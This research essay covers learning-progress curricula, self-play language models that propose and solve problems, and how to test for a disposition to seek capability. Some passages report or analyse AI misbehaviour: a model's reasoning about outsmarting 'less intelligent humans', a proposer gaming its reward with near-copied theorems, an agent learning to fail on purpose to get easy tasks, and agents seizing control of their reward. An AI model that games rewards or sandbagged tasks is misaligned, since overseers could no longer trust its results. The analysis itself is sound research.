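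$$ALP(g) = \lvert C_{\theta_{now}}(g) - C_{\theta_{old}}(g) \rvert$$

If the agent learns to grow one kind of plant, its predicted chance of growing another kind that it has never tried may rise from 0.05 to 0.15. The estimated progress on that second goal is then 0.10, so the chooser becomes more likely to pick it. The chooser picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress, except for a share of picks made at random, which falls from 100% to 20%. The actor receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

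MAGELLAN's agents reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories. Agents that measured progress separately for each goal never mastered the carnivore category. Agents that measured it for expert-defined groups of goals learned somewhat faster than MAGELLAN's, but the experts had already separated possible goals from impossible ones. On goals it had never encountered, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for predictions based on the expert-defined groups.

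Kim and colleagues also compared a learned model with an older copy of itself, but they used the result as a reward, while Gaven and colleagues use it only to sample goals. The predictor is rewarded for accuracy rather than progress, so it should predict 0.3 for a goal that the agent reaches 30% of the time, whether or not that rate is rising.

Gaven and colleagues also varied how much the predictor and actor shared. In the standard version, each has its own *adapter*, a small set of trainable weights added to the same frozen language model. When the predictor and actor trained a single shared adapter, the agents learned more slowly and had not mastered carnivores by the end of training, so training weights for one role can affect how well they perform in another.

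### Three questions for placing a system

These agents differ from one another, and from agents with an outside teacher, in three ways that a description such as "curious" or "self-directed" can hide:

- Do the developers deploy the chooser along with the actor?
- Does progress train the chooser, or score the options among which it chooses?
- Do the chooser and the actor share weights?

Learning progress can be used to score tasks or to train the network that chooses them. In scoring, a program measures progress on each task and a fixed rule favours tasks with high scores. In training, progress is used to change the network's weights so that it makes similar choices again. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) describes a clear case of training, in which the teacher is a reinforcement learning agent whose reward depends on the student's relative improvement. A bandit is closer to scoring because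 it learns only a number or a weight for each task.

| System | Chooser deployed with the actor? | Role of progress in the chooser | Weights shared with the actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit teacher | No | Updates a score for each task | No |
| Environment-design teacher (PAIRED) | No | None: estimated regret trains the chooser | No |
| CURIOUS | Yes, if the agent is to go on learning | Scores modules | No |
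| Control What You Can | Yes, if the agent is to go on learning | Scores tasks, together with surprise | No |
| MAGELLAN | Yes, if the agent is to go on learning | Scores goals, through predicted success | Only the frozen language model |
| Robot with Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity | Yes | Scores actions | No separate actor: the choosing rule picks the actions |

The answers for the three autotelic agents depend on what the developers want. Colas and colleagues tested their arm on goals that the experimenters had picked, and this test needs only the actor. A company that wanted an arm to stack cubes on request could deploy it without the chooser.

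### Moving the bandit into the robot

In the table, a bandit teacher and CURIOUS differ mainly in whether the component that chooses tasks counts as part of the agent. Suppose that a bandit on a training server picks a robot's goals by learning progress and sends them over a network. If an engineer copies the bandit's code, unchanged, onto the robot's own computer, the robot becomes autotelic. Colas and colleagues note in their survey that developers can often convert an agent with externally set goals into an autotelic one by building the process that generates the goals into the agent.

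The move does not change the training. If both versions draw the same random numbers, the robot attempts the same goals, earns the same rewards and ends up with exactly the same weights in its actor. The actor therefore has the same tendencies whether it was trained on the robot's computer or from the server.

With the bandit on board, the robot can keep practising whatever it is improving at after it leaves the laboratory, even in places its developers never saw, whereas without it the robot waits for someone to give it a goal. The robot and bandit together have a lasting tendency to practise, which could matter a great deal to people who share a building with the robot. But this tendency depends on a few lines of code. If an engineer deletes them, the robot keeps its skills but stops choosing its own practice. If the engineer leaves them in but freezes the actor's weights, the bandit measures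 only chance variation, so it picks goals more or less at random.

Suppose the engineer replaces the bandit with an extra output of the actor's own network. This output selects the next goal, and training reinforces its choices according to the progress that follows. Progress now changes the weights that also control the robot's movements. After training, the engineer could delete the code that measured progress, and the network would still tend to choose the goals that training had reinforced. Again, it doesn't matter where the network runs, and it could stay on the server throughout.

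### One model that sets problems and solves them

Some language models come close to this last arrangement. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play two roles. As the *proposer*, it writes a short program and an input for it. As the *solver*, it tries to predict such a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from examples. A computer runs the programs to check the answers, so training needs no problems written by people.

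The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To calculate the proposer's reward, the training program has the solver attempt the problem several times and takes its success rate $s$:

$$r_{propose} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues write that the model proposes tasks that "maximize its own learning progress", but this formula measures difficulty. If the solver gets a problem right in four of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.5, and if it gets the problem right only once, the proposer earns 0.875. Like learnability, this reward can go to problems on which the solver is stuck or just lucky. The system does reject programs that behave randomly, by running each one twice and comparing the results.

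The rewards for both roles update the same weights, so the reward for proposing problems also trains the solver, although in this case it is not a reward for progress.

Rewarding the model for writing good problems also seems to contribute little to its ability. One model's average score on mathematics and coding tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 with the full method. In a separate comparison on another model, training it both to write and to solve problems gave a score of 46.8, while training it only to solve them gave 45.4. The solver-only model still wrote its own problems, but earned no reward for writing good ones.

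Zhao and colleagues report one output in which a Llama model trained with their method wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This might suggest a change in the model's aims, but it is weak evidence that rewarding the proposer caused one, because they ran the solver-only comparison on a different model.

### Rewarding the proposer for improvement

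Other researchers have replaced difficulty with a measure of progress. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, start with two copies of one language model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes sets of 64 mathematics problems with answers. The student trains on a set for ten steps, then attempts a sample of hard problems from a collection that the original model failed 128 times out of 128. The teacher's reward is the gain in the student's accuracy:

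$$R = \text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy before training}$$

This method, called SOAR, can reward problems that lead to progress on other problems, which an ordinary progress-driven bandit does not count. The teacher never sees the hard problems, but it can learn to write easier ones that help the student solve them. The problems it wrote raised the student's single-attempt accuracy fourfold on hard problems from one benchmark and twofold on those from another.

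The two copies have separate weights once training begins. The reward for progress changes the teacher, while the student learns only from whether its answers match the teacher's. Progress is therefore a curriculum-level signal for the student, as it is with a bandit teacher, and an agent-level signal for the teacher, although the teacher is rewarded for the student's progress rather than its own. Which signal matters depends on which copy the developers deploy.

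Measuring progress directly takes a lot of computation. Sundaram and colleagues test the student on 64 hard problems at a time, so one more correct answer raises its accuracy by only 0.016, and they have to average over several training runs to reduce noise. *GASP* (2026) lists this among the method's practical limits, along with the computation needed to retrain and retest the student for each reward.

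*CompassPlay* (2026) avoids the extra training by estimating progress from gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed problem, and $g_{ref}$ the gradient on a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the proposed problem lowers the reference loss by about

$$\eta\,\langle g, g_{ref} \rangle$$

The product in brackets is large when the two gradients are large and point in similar directions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two problems with the same success rate can therefore earn very different rewards.

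In the coding experiments, one model both proposes tasks and solves them. This case is the hardest to classify because an estimate of the model's progress is used as a reward to update its own weights. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for three ways of rewarding the proposer.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None: only the solver's answers earn reward | 55.0 | 48.0 |
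| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Estimated progress | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The progress reward's advantage in mathematics is uncertain. It was 2.7 points over the difficulty reward, but each reward had only three runs, and the runs with the progress reward varied by about that much. The version without a proposer reward had only one run.

A second experiment, on proving theorems, used separate models for the two roles. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proof served as the reference. After 75 rounds of training, 96% of the proposer's eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem, many with only the names changed. The gradients matched almost perfectly, but the solver had little new to learn. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. A learner trained on estimated progress may thus come to favour whatever raises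 the estimate.

### What the proposer's reward can teach the solver

When both roles share weights, the proposer's reward reaches the weights that act, but it reinforces only the text of the proposals. Let $\theta$ be the shared weights, $\tau$ a proposed problem and $r(\tau,\theta)$ the proposer's reward, which depends on the weights because it depends on the solver. The full gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

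$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\tau,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r(\tau,\theta)\big]$$

The term with the logarithm makes well-rewarded proposals more likely. The second term would change the solver so that the same proposals earned more reward. It would train the solver to fail more often if the reward were for difficulty, and to learn more from each problem if the reward were for progress. The usual policy-gradient training leaves out the second term by treating the reward as a fixed number, which it credits to the words of the proposal.

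Any effect on the solver must therefore come from the overlap between the roles. Skills could plausibly carry over from one role to the other. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains one model to write and solve optimisation problems, and reports that practice at writing valid problems directly improves the model's ability to formulate them as a solver. It is less clear that a preference for instructive problems would also carry over. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes the proposer's objective as shaping the curriculum and the solver's as completing the task, and the prompt always specifies which role the model is playing.

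The training also never makes the model give up one reward for the other. In the example with three doors, the agent had to forgo easy successes at A to practise B. In Absolute Zero, a hard problem makes the solver fail more often, but those failures raise the proposer's reward as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. The training program also compares each role's rewards only with the average for that role and type of problem. So even a proposer that reliably picks useful practice has not learned to give up success at a task for it. As a solver, the model never chooses its own problem, so its test scores don't show whether it would choose useful practice over an easy success.

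## What counts as a disposition to seek capability

An agent has a *disposition to seek capability* if it has a stable tendency to give up some immediate benefit to become more competent later. To test for this, an experimenter has to let the agent choose between useful practice and an easy success.

### A definition with a price

Suppose that option $i$ offers an expected reward of $r_i$ now and an expected gain in competence of $g_i$. A simple model of the agent's choices gives option $i$ the probability

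$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(w_r r_i + w_g g_i)}{\sum_k \exp(w_r r_k + w_g g_k)}$$

An experimenter can estimate the weights $w_r$ and $w_g$ from many of the agent's choices. The weights describe the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not calculate anything like them. The agent seeks capability if $w_g$ is above zero for many kinds of task and remains above zero from one occasion to the next. The ratio $w_g/w_r$ is how much immediate reward the agent will give up to gain one unit of competence.

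In the hall with three doors, where B gives 0.65 less reward than A, the agent favours B only if this ratio is above 6.5. An agent with a ratio of 2 would also have the disposition, but would usually pick A.

This definition excludes four things that can look similar:

- **Being capable.** An agent can be excellent at every task it knows and never choose to practise a new one.
- **Learning fast when taught.** If a teacher assigns B and the agent's success rate shoots up, this shows how well the training works. It doesn't show which door the agent would have picked.
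- **Exploring at random.** An agent that picks doors at random practises B a third of the time and may learn a lot. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) calls this undirected exploration, in contrast to exploration that depends on the agent's abilities. If an experimenter moves the learnable task to another door, a random agent's choices stay the same.
- **Having a selection rule that favours progress.** The tendency then belongs to the designer's rule and not to the trained network, as in CURIOUS.

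### Better weights or a new skill

An agent can become more competent when training changes its weights. It can also improve within an episode by remembering something it has learned, such as a recipe or a route, or by making a tool. An agent with frozen weights can improve only within an episode or through notes it carries from one episode to the next.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) treat learning within an episode as a boundary case for language models. A model's predictions improve as observations build up in its context, the text it is working from. But the improvement disappears when the context is cleared, unless the system has stored it elsewhere.

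Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so tests on released models can only measure whether they seek temporary or written-down skills. An agent could seek these skills without seeking better weights, or the reverse. To test whether an agent seeks better weights, an experimenter would have to let it choose its own training tasks while training continued.

The difference matters when a frozen agent enters the hall with three doors:

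| The frozen agent mostly picks | What this could mean |
|---|---|
| A (95% success) | It has no disposition to seek capability, or one too weak to outweigh the loss of 0.65 |
| B (30% success) | Earlier training made B's door attractive, and the habit has remained |
| C (coin flip) | It favours uncertain results or middling difficulty |
| All three about equally | It chooses at random |

None of these picks is good evidence of the disposition. If the agent was learning B through changes to its weights, freezing them keeps its success rate at 30%. It then gives up 0.65 per episode by picking B and gains nothing. An agent that sought capability and could tell that its weights were frozen would pick A.

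A fairer test gives the frozen agent a memory and something to learn with it. Suppose B is now a puzzle the agent can work out within the episode, so the agent's success rate starts at 30% and rises by 10 percentage points with each attempt. C is still a coin flip. Practising B is then worthwhile if the agent has a use for the skill.

### Instrumental and intrinsic seeking

An agent's seeking of a skill is *instrumental* if it seeks the skill because it leads to further reward, and *intrinsic* if it seeks the skill even where it leads to none. *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer, 2021) draws the same distinction for people, between exploring uncertain options to earn more in the long run and wanting information for the sake of knowing.

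Suppose that after seven attempts at B the agent can always succeed at task D, which it could not do before and which gives a reward of 2. Those seven attempts earn a total of 4.2 on average, which is 2.45 less than the 6.65 from seven attempts at A. Each later attempt at D earns 1.05 more on average than an attempt at A. After three attempts at D, the agent's average total reward is therefore higher than if it had attempted only A.

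An agent that seeks skill only as a means to reward should start practising B if it has ten or more attempts left, and stay with A if it has nine or fewer. An agent that still starts on B with five attempts left gives up reward to learn a skill it will never use.

This last round is the clearest way to separate the two motives, but an agent that has always had time to use its skills may never have learned to take the remaining time into account. It would then practise to the end out of habit. Its behaviour would fit the definition of intrinsic seeking, even though the habit came from instrumental rewards. The experimenter should at least tell the agent that the round is the last and check that this information changes its other choices.

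### The other tests

A claim that an agent has the disposition should also pass four other tests.

The agent must have a free choice among tasks, enough information to tell where it is improving, and an obligation to do the task it picks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the one they chose. The models showed stable preferences, such as picking the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The experiment shows that researchers can measure what language models choose to do, but disliking tedious tasks is not the same as preferring to learn.

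A preference for hard tasks isn't a disposition to seek capability either, because a hard task may teach a model nothing. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 3,600 artificial tasks in which that model's preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than any other tested model's did. An experimenter can distinguish a preference for difficulty from a disposition to seek capability by offering a learnable task and a random one with the same initial success rate.

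The experimenter should also switch off any reward for progress and freeze the weights. While the reward continues, picking B may simply be the best way to earn it. If the reward stops but training continues, the agent will gradually learn to prefer A, and the test will measure how quickly its old preference fades.

For a preference for informative actions to count as a disposition in the trained weights, it has to remain after the experimenter removes the signal that rewards learning. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test that looks for the opposite result. Among actions of similar value for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and they expect this preference to disappear when the signal is removed. The test is a good way to show that the signal drives the system's choices, but a selection rule like the one in CURIOUS would pass it.

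Practice must also require the agent to give up *immediate reward*. If all the doors give the same reward, the slightest preference is enough to make an agent choose B. An experimenter can raise the reward for A in steps until the agent stops choosing B, and so estimate how much reward it will give up for B. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model Claude Opus 4 sometimes passed up a more productive option to pause and reflect, and described the pause as good for its own learning. The model did give something up, but its description of the pause is weak evidence that it learned anything or that it paused in order to learn.

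Finally, the tasks should be *unfamiliar*. An agent rewarded for practising B may have learned only to go through B's door. An agent with a general disposition should find and practise the learnable task among new tasks with new names and positions.

### How people choose what to practise

Researchers have run some of these tests on people. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues gave 382 people a game much like the three-task example. Players guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster would like. The tastes of three monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth family's tastes were random. After some required practice with each family, players could choose which family to guess about on each of 250 trials.

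The experimenters told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could for a test, and told the other 186 to play however they liked. Fifty-two of those 186 still mastered all three learnable families.

Ten and colleagues then fitted each player's choices with a formula like the one above, using the player's recent success rate and recent learning progress. For more than 70% of players in each group, the two measures together explained the choices better than either did alone. Of the players who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low success rates. The players who mainly followed progress also spent less time on the random monsters.

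This is good evidence that people's choices respond to progress even when nobody asks them to learn, but people differ a great deal. Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer compared 16 formulas on 159 of the players who were free to do as they liked. The formula that most often fit best combined the success rate with changes in both success and uncertainty, but other combinations fit many players better.

People can also notice progress before their first success. Someone trying the combinations of a padlock fails every time until it opens, but each failure leaves fewer combinations to try. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this *latent learning progress*. They measure what remains to be done on a goal as

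$$1 - \frac{\text{action sequences tried}}{\text{action sequences possible}}$$

and set it to zero once the player has succeeded. In their game, 175 people chose which of six potions to brew and then guessed the recipe. A recipe that puts two of four ingredients in the right order has 12 possibilities, so after nine different failures a quarter of them remain.

A formula using latent progress and success rate best described an estimated 63% of the players, compared with 12% for one using ordinary progress and success rate. Latent progress would also help with a task like D, but only if the learner knows the possibilities and remembers which it has tried.

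### Language models and the potion game

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing measurement of the disposition in language models. It ran five models through a text version of the same game, 50 times each, and compared their results with those of the 175 people.

After a short practice with assigned potions, the model chooses a potion 144 times. Each time, it picks two or four ingredients in order and sees whether the flask fills. It then takes a surprise test in which it tries to make each of the six potions four times, without feedback. The program adds every result to the model's prompt, so the model can learn from its history although its weights don't change.

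The table shows average results. The last two columns cover the free choices.

| Player | Correct while learning | Correct at test | Chose the same potion again | Chose a two-ingredient potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
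| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B beat people while learning but did much worse at test. They typically found the recipe for one easy potion and brewed it over and over, which is like going through A's door every time in the three-task example. Both models had a median test score of 0.17, the score of a player that knows one recipe in six and gets the others wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It switched between potions about as often as they did and got nearly every recipe right at test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the same potion but almost never got it right, so repetition alone is hard to interpret. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched more often than people but learned little.

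Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's score during learning to 0.99, but its test score reached only 0.32. It became better at brewing potions but not much more likely to try new ones. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words made little difference to most models, although Claude learned much more in the acrobatic version.

In the original study, Molinaro and colleagues found a group of eight people who, like GPT-5, kept returning to a few solved potions. Their average fell from 0.67 while learning to 0.46 at test.

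The game lets players choose freely among unfamiliar tasks, and trying a new potion means giving up a guaranteed success. But a filled flask has no value outside the game, so the experiment can't measure how much a model would give up to gain a skill. The game also has no announced last round. Some potions are ingredients for others, so a player may learn one recipe in order to find another. And Gemini may have tried every potion because it took the prompt as a request to complete the game.

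The results are even weaker evidence of where such a tendency comes from. The developers of the commercial models haven't published their training signals, and the experiment includes no model trained on learning progress for comparison. A difference between Gemini and GPT-5 could come from almost any difference in their training.

### Later tests

All five models have since been superseded. Molinaro and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web browser. It chose correctly in 27% of learning trials and 18% of test trials, and tended to repeat its choices whether or not they worked. This result is hard to compare with GPT-5's because the format was different.

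A longer test gave more favourable results. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents for 30 hours, each on its own copy of a simulated island, with no task or reward. Every hour the program cleared each agent's context and reset its island, but kept the agent's files.

The agents climbed hills, built towers and ran experiments. One agent tested whether a block flies higher when thrown in mid-jump, and recorded that it does. Afterwards, Cloos and colleagues set four goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and the experienced agents generally did better than new agents. When the researchers deleted an agent's notes on a technique, the agent did worse at the goal that required that technique.

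The agents had therefore gained real skills, which they kept in their files. It is less clear whether they chose activities in order to gain those skills. They gave up no reward by experimenting, and some spent many hours laying out patterns on the ground. A file in their workspace also described them as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. Only five further runs with the same model left it out.

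### A policy trained on progress within an episode

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making the comparison missing from the potion experiment. It trains a policy that collects observations for a second model with frozen weights, which learns to predict an environment from the observations in its context. Because this second model improves within the episode, a program can measure its progress without retraining it.

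One of their rewards compares the model's predictions with and without a given observation $s_t$:

$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \big[\log p(s_{t'} \mid \text{history}) - \log p(s_{t'} \mid \text{history without } s_t)\big]$$

If seeing $s_t$ raises the model's probability of a later observation from 0.25 to 0.50, that observation adds 0.69 to the reward.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in general, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions exactly measures how much an observation reveals about the environment. For example, seeing where a ball is now helps a model predict where it will be next, even if the model already knows how balls move, so the formula rewards the observation as if the model had learned something. The problem disappears if the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses among separate experiments. In such cases,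 the reward approaches the right value as episodes get longer, and in controlled tests the trained policies explored optimally.

Researchers train this policy over many environments so that it can explore a new one, which makes it a good candidate for the tests with unfamiliar tasks and with the progress reward switched off. But it has no other reward, so it gives up nothing by exploring. Its exploration also improves another model's predictions rather than its own success at tasks. To find out whether rewarding progress creates a disposition to seek capability, researchers would need to add a task reward and compare the policy with one trained on that reward alone.

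## The argument that only a reward to the agent can create the disposition

Without that comparison, the case for needing a progress reward rests mainly on how training assigns credit. The argument has four premises:

1. Training strengthens a tendency only if the tendency raises the reward that the algorithm credits to the agent's own choices.
2. When a teacher picks the tasks, the agent's choices get credit for task reward alone.
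3. When the agent receives a reward for learning progress, the choices that bring progress get credit for it.
4. A tendency that gets credit becomes a lasting disposition.

Therefore, only a progress reward paid to the agent can create a disposition to seek capability.

The conclusion claims that a progress reward to the agent can create the disposition and that nothing else can. Premises 3 and 4 support the first claim by describing how the reward would produce the disposition, and premises 1 and 2 support the second by ruling out the teacher as a source. Either claim could be false while the other is true. If habits learned from a progress reward always wore off, the first claim would be false, but a teacher would be no better. If ordinary task reward could also lead agents to practise, the second would be false, but a progress reward might still work.

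Premise 3 is more secure than the others and needs little defence as long as the agent's actions affect the signal and the signal is large enough to matter. Kim and colleagues' controller, for example, learned to turn towards whatever was producing progress.

### What a teacher's student gets credit for

A teacher that adapts to its student gives the student some influence over its own tasks. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, write the process as a loop of two updates:

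$$w_{k+1} = U(w_k;\, D_k) \qquad\quad p_{k+1} = C(p_k,\, H_{k+1})$$

In round $k$, the student, with weights $w_k$, collects a batch of experience $D_k$ on tasks drawn from the distribution $p_k$ and learns from it. The curriculum rule $C$ then uses the training history $H_{k+1}$, such as the student's returns and success rates, to set the next distribution. The student's behaviour in one round therefore affects which tasks it gets in the next, and training could in principle reinforce the behaviour for that effect.

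To see whether it does, let $m(x)$ be the probability that the teacher draws task $x$, and $V(x)$ the agent's expected return on it. Both depend on the agent's weights $\theta$. The average return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x m(x)\,V(x)$$

and by the product rule its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \sum_x m(x)\,\nabla V(x) \;+\; \sum_x V(x)\,\nabla m(x)$$

The sum with $\nabla V$ makes the agent better at the tasks it gets, while the sum with $\nabla m$ would change the agent so that the teacher gave it tasks with higher returns. Ordinary training computes only the sum with $\nabla V$, because the policy-gradient update changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, and the teacher's draw of a task is not one of those actions. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the same split, in which the teacher maximises a measure of its own and the student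 maximises expected return in the standard way.

Dropping the other term can change where training stops. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) studies predictive models that alter the data they learn from, such as a bank's risk score that leads customers to open more credit lines. It derives a gradient with the same two parts and shows that a common method ignores one of them by treating the data as fixed. In a version of the paper's simplest example, a model has one adjustable number $\theta$, its loss is $z\theta$, and the data $z$ average $2\theta + 1$. The true average loss is then $2\theta^2 + \theta$, which has its minimum of $-0.125$ at $\theta = -0.25$. A method that treats $z$ as fixed stops where $z$ averages zero, at $\theta = -0.5$, where the true average loss is 0.

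*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most work in reinforcement learning ignores how a deployed policy changes its own environment.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues' experiments show some of what a student is not rewarded for. They trained students for two billion steps on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. Students taught with PLR scored higher than students trained on random levels, but their internal representations became less varied and their value functions got worse at ranking outcomes. On the most complex tasks, the teacher kept prioritising levels that the students rarely solved. When the researchers capped the size of the network's weights and changed how it predicted value, the students did better under the same curriculum rule.

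A student rewarded for its future progress would have some incentive to stay able to learn. These students had no such incentive, and the researchers had to preserve that ability themselves. This supports premise 2 only weakly, because the students may have had no way to prevent the decline in the simulation.

### What the missing term would reward

Suppose that a programmer restored the term with $\nabla m$. In the three-task example, the agent's expected return is 0.95 on A, 0.30 on B and 0.50 on the coin flip. Moving one percentage point of the draws from B to A would raise its average return by

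$$0.01 \times (0.95 - 0.30) = 0.0065$$

and moving it from A to B would lower it by the same amount. The restored term would therefore push the agent towards being given A, the task it has already mastered. B's progress of 0.10 doesn't appear in the calculation at all.

With a progress-driven teacher, the effect would be harmful. Assigning B in every episode lowers the agent's average reward, but ordinary training doesn't penalize any action for that. The restored term would penalize the agent's visible improvement at B, because that improvement led the teacher to choose B. This would conflict with the ordinary term, which would still reinforce success at B.

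A programmer could restore part of the missing term by accident. Suppose the training program joins several tasks into one episode, and the agent's result on B decides the next three tasks. The agent gets B three more times if it succeeds and A three times if it fails. Ignoring discounting, the expected return is $1 + 3 \times 0.30 = 1.90$ for success and $3 \times 0.95 = 2.85$ for failure, so the agent would learn to fail at B.

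*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing how the learner is trained can reveal it. Here, joining the tasks reveals an incentive to get easy work.

These sums hold the agent's skills fixed. Over a whole training run, practicing B now would raise $V(B)$ later, so an agent could gain by getting B early. But that gain would come from later success at B, which is still task reward. Premise 2 therefore holds, except that "task reward alone" is too strong, because some students also receive exploration bonuses, like the one in Minecraft. The argument requires only that the student's choices get no credit for progress itself, and this is true under the teachers discussed earlier.

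### Habits that fade

Premise 4 is that a tendency that gets credit will last. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) observed what happens to habits when a curiosity reward keeps changing. They trained two simulated robots, an arm with two cubes and a humanoid, for 100,000 episodes each with no task. The reward grew with a world model's prediction error. This rewards surprise rather than progress, but it too falls as the model learns, so the agent has to keep moving on to new behaviour.

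The table follows one training run for each robot.

| Episodes so far | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First few thousand | Pushes both cubes around | Learns to stay upright |
| About 15,000 | Prefers the red cube and starts lifting it | Stumbles forwards and backwards |
| About 30,000 | Lifts a cube reliably | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| About 40,000 | Carries cubes a long way, but holds them lower | Balances on one foot, then learns to sit down |
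| About 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Goes back to balancing, with knee bends |

Each behaviour lasted for thousands of episodes before another replaced it. Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five of these frozen copies while it explored. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as a set of practice rewards hand-designed for the purpose. The old weights therefore still encoded lifting after the current policy had moved on to another behaviour.

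The policy lost these habits because it had no memory. Its only input was the current state of the robot and its surroundings, so it could hold just one set of action probabilities for each state. When the arm was next to a cube, lifting the cube earned a reward at 20,000 episodes, but carrying it away earned a reward at 40,000. The state looked the same both times, so training replaced the old response with the new one. The system also stored only a limited number of past experiences with their rewards and discarded the oldest first, so eventually it had no experiences left to train on in which the earlier behaviour was rewarded.

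However, a habit can remain after the reward that created it disappears. Suppose the agent in the hall with three doors receives ten times as much reward for progress as for success. B's door is then worth $0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30$, against 0.95 for A, so the agent learns to choose B. If its success rate on B later stalls at 60%, that door is worth only 0.60, and training moves the agent back to A. But if the rate levels off at 95%, both doors are worth 0.95, and the average update does not remove the preference for B, even though the agent no longer learns anything there.

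Both outcomes concern one particular door, so neither is a disposition to seek capability. Like Kim and colleagues' controller, an agent can't learn a general rule of following progress without some record of its recent results, in memory or as an input. The source of progress also has to change often enough during training that following it works better than any fixed habit. Training would then keep reinforcing the rule while particular habits formed and faded. Groth and colleagues' policy had no such record, so its fading habits refute premise 4 only for agents that also lack one.

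### Whether the agent comes to want the reward

Even if the reward creates a lasting disposition, that disposition may not be a desire for progress. Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that policy-gradient training does not, in general, produce agents that aim at reward. The updates make certain actions more likely in certain situations. The agent's later aims depend on what those updates have produced in it, and may not include reward.

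Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as a rule for grabbing trash in the middle of its view. The robot may later work out that the button drives its training. But no update has strengthened a plan to press the button, and a robot that cares about tidying would have a reason not to press it, since doing so might make the robot stop tidying.

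A natural objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If every training level has one red object and that object is always the goal, training favours agents that head for red things as strongly as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people aim to do that.

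The same reasoning applies to a progress reward. In the hall, progress has always come with B's door, with a task the agent often fails, and perhaps with unfamiliar situations. The reward could teach the agent to prefer any of these, and they would occur separately only when the agent met new tasks.

Several researchers disagreed in the comments on the essay. Paul Christiano argued that a policy of choosing whatever is likely to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the reward-seeking policy. Steve Byrnes proposed a weaker claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, reward and task completion may be perfectly correlated, and the agent could come to want either or both. If it wants task completion and is clever enough, it might avoid the situations that would teach it to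 want reward.

Christiano thought this plausible only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which rarely happens. Lukas Finnveden added that Byrnes's story is more plausible when reward and task completion diverge only in a few extreme cases, such as the agent seizing control of its reward, than when they always differ slightly.

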